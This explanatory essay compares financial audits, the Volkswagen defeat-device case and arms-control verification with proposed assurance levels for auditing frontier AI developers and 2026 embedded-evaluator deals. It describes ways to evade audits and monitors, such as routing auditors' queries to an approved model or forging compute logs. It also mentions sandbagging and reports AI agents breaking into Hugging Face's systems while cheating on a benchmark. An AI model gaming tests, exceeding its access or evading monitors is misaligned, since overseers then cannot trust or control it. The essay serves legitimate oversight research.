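# Verifying arms control when the inspected party may deceive

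## What does an ordinary audit take on trust?

Arms-control verification means judging whether a state keeps an agreement that limits its weapons or related activities. The inspector may be another state, an international body or an auditor. The inspected party is usually a state, though recent proposals for agreements on advanced AI would also subject companies to inspection. The inspected party may have strong reasons to cheat, and it can hide cheating because it owns the sites, keeps the records and controls who enters. Verification therefore has to work even when the inspected party lies.

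Most outside checking happens under milder conditions than arms control. People who examine company accounts, food factories and new car models all rely heavily on documents and explanations from the companies they are examining. Audits of company accounts have unusually detailed written rules, which makes it easier to see where auditors rely on the company.

### Audit and assurance

An audit is an independent examination of someone's claims against agreed criteria. In a financial audit, the claims are the financial statements a company's management prepares, and the criteria are accounting rules. Assurance is the confidence an audit gives lenders, shareholders and others who rely on the statements but cannot check them themselves.

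Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the practitioner mostly questions management and compares figures, such as this year's profit margin with last year's, then concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statements are materially wrong. An error is material if it is large or important enough to sway a reader's decision. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence, such as documents, stock counts and confirmations from banks and customers, and ends in a positively worded opinion. An annual audit gives reasonable assurance, which *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) describes as high but not absolute, without attaching a percentage to "high". The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued the standard, and more than 130 jurisdictions use the board's standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler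 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparable scale for audits of AI developers, the AI Assurance Levels.

### Error, fraud and the auditor's duties

A misstatement in the accounts is fraud if it is intentional and error if it is not. Fraud can be harder for an auditor to find because the person responsible may conceal it. When a clerk enters a figure twice by mistake, the supporting papers remain intact, so a routine comparison of ledger and invoice will tend to expose the error. A finance director who books a sale that never happened can forge the invoice as well. The IAASB therefore warns that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud. It also rates fraud by management as harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter the records and override the controls that would stop a subordinate.

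These warnings appear in ISA 240, the standard on the auditor's responsibilities relating to fraud. The IAASB approved a revision in March 2025 and issued it that July. The revision applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year, it first applies to the audit of their 2027 accounts.

Some duties in ISA 240 apply even when nothing looks wrong. The auditor must presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue, and must treat management override as a risk at every company. The auditor must also test journal entries (the individual bookings in the ledger), obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, and vary the choice and timing of procedures so the company cannot predict them.

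An auditor who suspects fraud must find out what happened, starting by asking an appropriate level of management and, where the circumstances call for it, the people who oversee management, typically the board. If the company is running its own investigation, the auditor evaluates it. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the partner in charge decides whether the audit needs extra procedures and considers the effect on earlier years' audits. If the auditor identifies a misstatement due to fraud, the auditor reconsiders the reliability of everything management has said and of the evidence already in the file. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decide how that affects the published opinion, and in exceptional circumstances may withdraw from the audit. Whether to tell an outside authority depends on law, regulation and professional ethics. The auditor never rules on whether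 fraud has occurred in the legal sense.

This procedure relies on there being honest people above the dishonest ones. An auditor who distrusts a manager can go to the board, and one who distrusts the board may be able to go to a regulator. But an inspector who distrusts a government has no higher office in that country to turn to. Accountants regard fraud by top management with the staff's collusion as the hardest case, and a treaty inspector has to plan for the equivalent from the start.

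### Three working assumptions

An ordinary audit assumes that most records are genuine. Before its revision, ISA 240 said outright that auditors could accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB removed the sentence because it might undermine the duty to investigate doubtful documents, as its staff explain in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025). But the same principle survives in ISA 200, the standard on the overall objectives of an audit, and the revised ISA 240 still does not require auditors to carry out procedures designed to find forgeries. The duty to investigate begins when something looks wrong, such as serial numbers out of sequence or an electronic document last edited after its supposed completion. An older text for Britain and Ireland, in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards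 and Guidance*, says that an audit "rarely involves the authentication of documents". This makes economic sense, because authenticating every invoice would cost a great deal and most invoices are real.

Auditors also assume that samples are representative. They examine a fraction of a company's transactions and draw conclusions about the rest, which is sound as long as the two groups are similar. Honest mistakes don't depend on which items the auditor will select, but a fraudster who can guess the selection will keep those items clean, which is why auditors must make their selections unpredictable.

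Finally, an ordinary audit assumes that the client does not control what the auditor sees, even though auditors work largely from the client's database and talk to the client's staff. ISA 240 treats open obstruction, such as trouble in getting access to records, facilities or customers, as a possible sign of concealment. A staged view gives the auditor no such warning, and the IAASB concedes that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. The usual remedy is to ask an outsider, for example by having a bank confirm a balance directly, but this helps only if the outsider is independent of the client.

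### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's diesel cars violated all three assumptions for years. A regulator's approval of new car models differs from a financial audit, but it relied on the same assumptions.

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. It must submit the results of emissions tests done under a published federal procedure. The application must also describe every auxiliary emission control device, which is any design element that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted justification counts as a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. Volkswagen accepted in its January 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that the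 EPA and the California Air Resources Board had issued certificates based on representations by Volkswagen employees.

Those representations show how records can mislead without any forgery. Volkswagen's staff described the diesel technology to the regulators in detail but left out the software that turned down the emissions controls outside the test. The readings in the applications may well have been accurate, since the cars ran clean during the test. The company deceived the regulators by omitting the software and claiming that the cars complied, which someone examining the documents for forgery could have missed.

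The engineers made sure that the test drive was an unrepresentative sample of the car's behaviour. They knew that regulators would run the cars through published patterns of speed and time on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. From 2006 they designed software to recognise those patterns. The car kept its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) within the limit when the software detected a test, and made its emissions controls substantially less effective at other times.

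Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the gap between laboratory and road emissions. They used portable instruments to test three diesel cars on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills. On the road, one car exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. On the official cycle in the Californian regulator's laboratory, the same two cars averaged 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, against a limit of roughly 0.04. The third car met the standard on every road route except the hill route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both high emitters were Volkswagens.

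Volkswagen tightened its control over what the tester saw with time. Around 2012 some cars on the road developed hardware failures, and the engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode too long, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start each car in road mode and switch to test mode only when it recognised a test. To help it recognise tests more reliably, they had it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. The EPA's violation notice, as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also listed vehicle speed, how long the engine had been running and barometric pressure among the inputs. Volkswagen used maintenance visits to install the new function in cars already on the road, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

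Volkswagen's managers controlled the explanations too. According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice agreement, engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. When regulators began asking about the road results in 2014, supervisors chose to conceal the software "while appearing to cooperate", and for more than a year the company offered technical fixes and explanations that avoided the real cause. It admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, with emissions of up to 40 times the standard. According to the Department of Justice, one of the company's three felony convictions was for obstruction of justice, because it had destroyed documents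 related to the scheme.

In the road study, Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars, confined their conclusions to those three, and found a discrepancy without identifying its cause. The manufacturer's admission came sixteen months after their report. Still, they got a true reading where the official test had failed, because they drove in conditions that the software did not recognize as a test and used instruments that the manufacturer had not supplied. A week after its first violation notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its oversight. Arms inspectors can adopt the same principle, but they would find it harder to apply, because anyone can buy a diesel car and test it on the road, while a missile factory is closed to visitors unless its government agrees to admit them.

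### From audit to verification

In arms control, a declaration is the inspected party's own account of its sites, items and activities, and it plays the part that financial statements play in an audit. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. If a state declares three uranium enrichment plants, with an accurate inventory for each, and secretly runs a fourth, its declaration is correct but incomplete. An inspector can test correctness by visiting the declared plants and comparing them with the paperwork, but testing completeness requires evidence about places that nobody has pointed out. In Volkswagen's application, the test results were a matter of correctness and the missing software was a matter of completeness.

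Monitoring means collecting data, and verification means judging from those data whether the inspected party complies. The road measurements of 2014 were monitoring. Verification followed more than a year later, when the EPA judged that the rules had been broken and issued the violation notice. Data alone are rarely enough for a judgement, because a high reading may come from cheating, a broken part or a steep hill, and someone has to decide which explanation fits and whether the rules forbid it.

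States can do part of the monitoring without the other side's help, using their own satellites, radars, seismic stations and other sensors, known as national technical means. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them and barred each side from interfering with the other's. Like the portable instruments on the Californian roads, they are valuable because the inspected party does not supply the equipment or handle the data. But the inspected party can still hide things from them. A satellite can count missile silos but cannot see through a roof, which is one reason some treaties add inspections on the ground, including challenge inspections at short notice.

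*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, with James McKeon) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification because writers on AI tend to conflate them. The first is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, mainly by detecting in good time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material that could go into weapons. The second is arms control between states, where the parties agree on limits and then judge whether the behaviour they observe fits them. Arms control verification has no standard form. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed highly intrusive checks, whereas the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance.

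Panda and McKeon call the first family "intra-state" and the second "inter-state". The labels are useful, but the first could be misread to mean that the government is on the inspector's side. An IAEA inspector looks at activities inside one country, and the party that might divert the material is the state itself. Safeguards inspectors need to know whether material has left peaceful use, so they need an account of all of it, including any that the state never declared. But parties to an arms treaty may only need to know whether the other side has more missiles than agreed, or has tested a weapon. In both families, the inspector's level of access is negotiated, and Panda and McKeon think domestic and international politics have obstructed robust verification more than any shortage of technology.

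## What must higher assurance levels add when deception is assumed?

Outsiders who check advanced AI developers have so far worked much like ordinary auditors, taking a good deal on trust. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to connect such audits with arms control. The scale runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). A level expresses how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whether favorable or not, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

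Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. At AAL-1 they largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2 they gather their own evidence but assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest. At AAL-3 they may look anywhere, but they assume that their monitoring works. At AAL-4 they test the monitoring too. Ordinary auditors make much the same assumptions about records, samples and the client's control over what they see.

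The table sets out the main terms. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements about training | One organisation or small team, with standard conflict-of-interest disclosures |
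| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs and data; records of compute use; staff interviews | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor, with cooling-off periods and varied sources of revenue |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several accredited auditors, with funding from a source other than the company; an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports |
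| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections of physical sites | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

### From company statements to direct evidence

At AAL-1, auditors examine one system. They run private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, make a limited attempt to get past the safeguards, and read what the company gives them. They can find abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They are likely to miss abilities that only skilled testers could reveal, and they cannot detect undisclosed training runs or intentional concealment.

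Such an audit can be right about the system and still mislead people about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who approves the public model may never see a riskier one in use inside the company. The company may also loosen a filter a week after the audit, or guard its public service well but leave the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) open to theft.

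AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, switch off all safeguards to see what the model does without them, and look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They check the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They also interview staff in several departments to learn whether people follow written procedures. This work can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and policies that staff don't follow.

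AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they can't rule out a determined cheat. For instance, they compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. But if the company could recognise the auditors' queries to its public service, it could send those queries to the approved model and everyone else's to a different one. Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test in much the same way. Auditors may also miss long-running concealment or a "shadow" system outside the sample.

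### Full access and doubtful instruments

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone shows otherwise. Auditors review major training runs and releases as they happen, and they track the use of computing power to find undisclosed runs. A certificate lapses automatically when something material changes. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the compute records are good enough. They do not expect it to catch a cheat who has corrupted the monitoring system, tampered with the hardware supply chain or arranged for several parties to collude. AAL-3 rests on the assumptions that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

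A very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than a set amount of compute, and auditors check this from logs generated by the chips in each data centre. A state that wants to break the agreement has a strong incentive to tamper with the logs, because one successful change hides the run from everyone who reads them. Even honest and competent auditors would then report finding no forbidden run. The rival may also doubt the auditors, particularly if they all live under the laws of the state they are auditing.

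AAL-4 auditors assume that their own equipment may be attacked. They take apart sample hardware to check for tampering, visit without warning, offer rewards to whistleblowers and have specialists try to fool the verification system. They aim to catch even relatively small hidden training runs by an opponent with ample resources and a strong motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call the result "treaty-grade" and have in mind cases such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards. Auditors could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an undiscovered flaw in a widely trusted cryptographic algorithm.

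Several teams with no shared dependencies must verify the findings at AAL-4. If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But if both teams rely on the same forged log, both will miss the violation, and adding a third team that reads that log would not help. The teams therefore need separate instruments and sources of information, and the inspected party should not be able to pick them all.

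### Obstacles to the two highest levels

Brundage and colleagues name three problems to solve before AAL-3 and AAL-4 become practical. The first is confirming that auditors have been shown everything, which is hard because a small act can matter a great deal. One employee could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors can reduce the problem by accounting for compute. If they know how many chips a company has and can explain 95% of the chips' working time, any hidden run has to fit into the remaining 5%. This works only if the list of chips is complete.

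The AI system may be a second source of deception, even if the company is honest. In January 2026 the authors thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. That July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Cheating on a benchmark is much less serious than planning to mislead auditors, but it means auditors can no longer assume that the system under test will cooperate.

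Higher assurance levels must find a way to monitor continuously, because findings about AI go out of date within days or weeks. An annual review may be enough for a company's governance, but each new training run needs a new check, and filters and settings need constant automatic monitoring. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to invalidate an earlier finding. One low-tech option is to place auditors inside the company with at least an employee's access, as US regulators do at nuclear power plants and the most important financial institutions. A more technical option is a data diode, a one-way link that could send a small, agreed signal out of a data centre without letting any commands in.

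The remaining obstacle is that the information that would reassure an auditor is often what the company or state most needs to protect. Companies can vet auditors and divide the secrets among them, or use cryptography to prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets both sides keep their secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

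If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company, with arbitration for disputes. They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent, but financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which warns readers without accusing the client. That would be too mild for a company suspected of cheating, because a cheating company would much prefer an inconclusive report to a damning one.

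But honest parties refuse access too. A government that is keeping its promises about AI training may still want to keep foreigners out of a data centre that also does military work. A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating if the government also rejects less intrusive checks.

### Rough costs and dates

The cost estimates, given "with very high uncertainty", are about $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for both AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-4 probably costs more than AAL-3 because it adds hardware teardowns, site inspections and extra teams, so their shared figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

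Their dates are just as tentative. They considered AAL-1 already possible and expected AAL-2 to be possible in early to mid-2026, given some investment in standard methods and trade-secret protection. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments came soon. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible. For now, they recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers (those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

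Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips. The ones that treaty verification needs most, such as meters built into the chips, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. AAL-4 auditors might manage without such meters by using site visits and existing chip features. They would still need compute measurements that a hostile state could not falsify, and nobody has demonstrated a way to get them.

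### No agreed meaning for "very high"

Accountants have loose definitions of limited and reasonable assurance, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that "very high assurance" has no settled meaning in auditing. They introduced the term to bring in the stricter demands of arms control. They say AAL-4 auditors should detect violations "quickly" and before significant harm occurs, but they don't specify a number of days, a probability of detection, or how small a "relatively small" hidden training run is. Two audit teams could therefore both claim to work at AAL-4 and have very different chances of catching the same violation.

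They reply that the levels are preliminary sketches, which a standards body should specify more rigorously after research and pilot audits. This is reasonable but incomplete, because some of the numbers also depend on the agreement that the auditors are checking. In the sample conclusion for AAL-3, the auditors rule out undisclosed runs above an "agreed threshold", which the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate. Until they do, the label AAL-4 will describe the effort behind an audit better than the audit's chance of success.

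According to the paper's summary, auditors at the highest assurance level can "rule out" materially significant deception. But the detailed description includes a caveat that is easier to defend: no verification regime provides absolute guarantees.

### Who pays the auditor, and who lets the auditor in

An auditor who needs the client's money has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They say the fee must never depend on the findings, but they don't think this is enough, because auditors may still want the client to hire them again.

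The usual safeguards for auditor independence fit the AI industry badly. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below that threshold, and the paper suggests that it may have to be higher. Cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors are also difficult, since perhaps a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Under the paper's proposal, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company.

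The paper favours funding audits from outside the audited company. The money could come from insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But the evidence on all these models is thin, and the paper recommends none of them, though it hopes for progress by the end of 2026. It requires outside payment only at AAL-3 and above.

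Auditors paid with outside money, such as a charity's, would still depend on companies for access. While audits are voluntary, a company can shut out a critical auditor the next time it builds a model. The paper describes this pressure in current practice, and notes that mandatory audits, standard contracts and regulators partly relieve it in other industries. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

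Some of the authors have a stake in the outcome because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems. Miles Brundage, the lead author, cofounded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, but he lists current and former employees of frontier developers among the donors. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits for using their models. None of this refutes the proposal, but it shows how hard it is to find experts in this field without ties to the companies.

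### How far practice had come by late 2026

The authors count among the first AAL-1 audits an October 2025 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In a later review, METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged later, including METR's own tests.

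METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on non-public material from an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers caught weak reasoning and a careless count, a good result for AAL-1. But Anthropic had supplied all this material, and reviewers who depend on a company's documents and answers have little chance of finding something it has decided to leave out.

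For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' raw step-by-step reasoning. Such access reduces the risk of approving a public model while missing a more dangerous internal one, though the companies still took part by choice. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Those systems monitor AI agents rather than the company, but the result is a reason not to assume, as AAL-3 auditors do, that monitoring works.

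In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

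Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators wanted to work inside AI developers. They had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

Anthropic went furthest, announcing on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic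 cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

This goes well beyond AAL-1, and in some respects beyond AAL-2, but it falls short of AAL-3, where several accredited auditors may examine any system and an oversight body can inspect their work. It would also do little against deception by the company's leaders. METR sees roughly what the risk teams see, so it would probably miss a project that the leaders hid from those teams.

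Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish, Reuters reported. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic will pay for that work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

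OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine questions including whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and will set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. This criticism seems right, because the agreements confine each evaluator to particular questions and materials.

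Apollo's terms include a mild form of adverse inference. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers can then draw their own inference from the refusal, though they won't know what the employee said.

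Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that explanation. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that fear spreads, evaluators who rely on staff interviews will learn less, whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

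The law has done little to compel outside evaluations. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent ones if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, although signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

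## How much detection is enough?

Even auditors working at AAL-4 could miss some violations, so a government that signs a treaty has to decide which ones it must catch and how soon. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave a well-known answer at US Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He defined effective verification as meaning that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States could detect it in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

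Under Nitze's standard, the inspectors' deadline depends on how long a response would take. Suppose a secret missile force would become dangerous four years after work on it began, and the other side would need three years to build a defence. Inspectors would then have one year to find the force. If they found it in the third year, they would have detected the violation too late to meet the standard.

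A treaty can also pass the test despite some failures. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty but did not declare another 72 missiles, all SS-23s, that it had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced it was eliminating its share. Even so, the US government's 1993 compliance report to Congress concluded that the treaty had, on balance, strengthened Western security.

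### Adequate, effective and near-certain

American officials spoke of "adequate" verification before "effective" became the usual word. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper on that year's treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, defines adequacy as a high enough chance of timely discovery to deter a significant violation. It argues that the United States easily met this standard. After the research stage, a new weapon must go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing it at each of these four stages, the chance of missing it at all four would be about 6%. But this calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and a disguise that works at one stage may also work at the next.

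Adequate and effective verification both require timely discovery of significant violations. The adequate standard puts more weight on deterrence, while Nitze's definition of effective verification states explicitly that the victim must be able to respond if deterrence fails. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced the adequate standard with the effective one, which it considered more stringent, and placed more emphasis on on-site inspection.

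The new standard left open what counts as significant. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed missile-tracking radars among the most serious of the Soviet violations it considered militarily significant. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the State Department and the Senate, thought the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but had no military significance for shooting down American missiles.

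A party could also cheat through many small breaches, none significant alone. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker therefore extended Nitze's definition to require that verification reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk to American security.

The Mershon paper argues against requiring near-certainty of catching even the smallest breach, because verification exists to protect the benefits of a treaty and a trivial breach does not threaten them. Near-certainty would also require inspectors to go almost anywhere. An article in War on the Rocks points out that each additional measure of assurance may expose information that a rival could use in a later crisis or war.

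### The IAEA's numbers

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary expresses the same idea in numbers. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into a bomb's metal components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
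|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The conversion times rest on the cautious assumption that the state has already built the plants, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. Inspectors have to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched fuel, because a state could turn the metal into bomb components within days.

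Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA built these ideas into its Safeguards Criteria, a standard set of inspection activities for each type of facility. The inspection goal has two components. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over a full accounting period. To meet the timeliness component, they must check often enough to conclude that nobody has diverted that much abruptly.

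The IAEA still uses the significant quantities, but for many states it has replaced the uniform Criteria with individual plans. Each plan has its own targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. For states without such a plan, the IAEA still relies mainly on the Criteria.

When inspectors check a random sample of items, they commonly aim for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, which the IAEA labels low, medium and high. The real chance may be lower, because an instrument can fail to detect that material is missing from an item. The IAEA puts no number on deterrence, which it calls "essentially non-quantifiable". It does watch for states removing small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, the kind of cheating that worried James Baker.

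Eight kilograms of plutonium matters so much because most countries under IAEA safeguards have promised to own no nuclear weapons. The same amount would hardly alter the balance between two states with thousands of warheads each. Inspectors therefore can't apply one treaty's threshold to another without asking what a violation would allow the cheating state to do.

### Three inspections or seven

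In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. According to a chronology in TIME, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union suggested three. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviets said they might agree to two or three.

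A misunderstanding had made the bargaining harder. Soviet officials believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered two to four inspections in an informal conversation without an interpreter. Kennedy told Khrushchev that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already a substantial reduction. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official history, records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections a treaty needed.

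The War on the Rocks article describes both three and seven inspections as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Science still had some influence. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson pointed to advances in detection and argued that, by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few.

Neither seven inspections a year nor three would have made detection nearly certain. If there had been 70 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, seven inspections would have given them a 10% chance of visiting any particular site, and three about a 4% chance. Intelligence might have helped them choose better, but seismology alone could not show that 10% was enough and 4% was too little. That depended on what a few secret tests would be worth to the Soviet Union and on what the United States would lose by having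 no treaty. Early in Kennedy's presidency, an expert panel had similarly argued that although a ban could hinder American weapons development, the government had to weigh that risk against the risks of its other options.

Khrushchev thought more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. In July 1963 he withdrew even the two or three he had offered, so an American concession might not have saved the full ban. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground testing continued, and that month the United States began preparing higher-yield underground tests.

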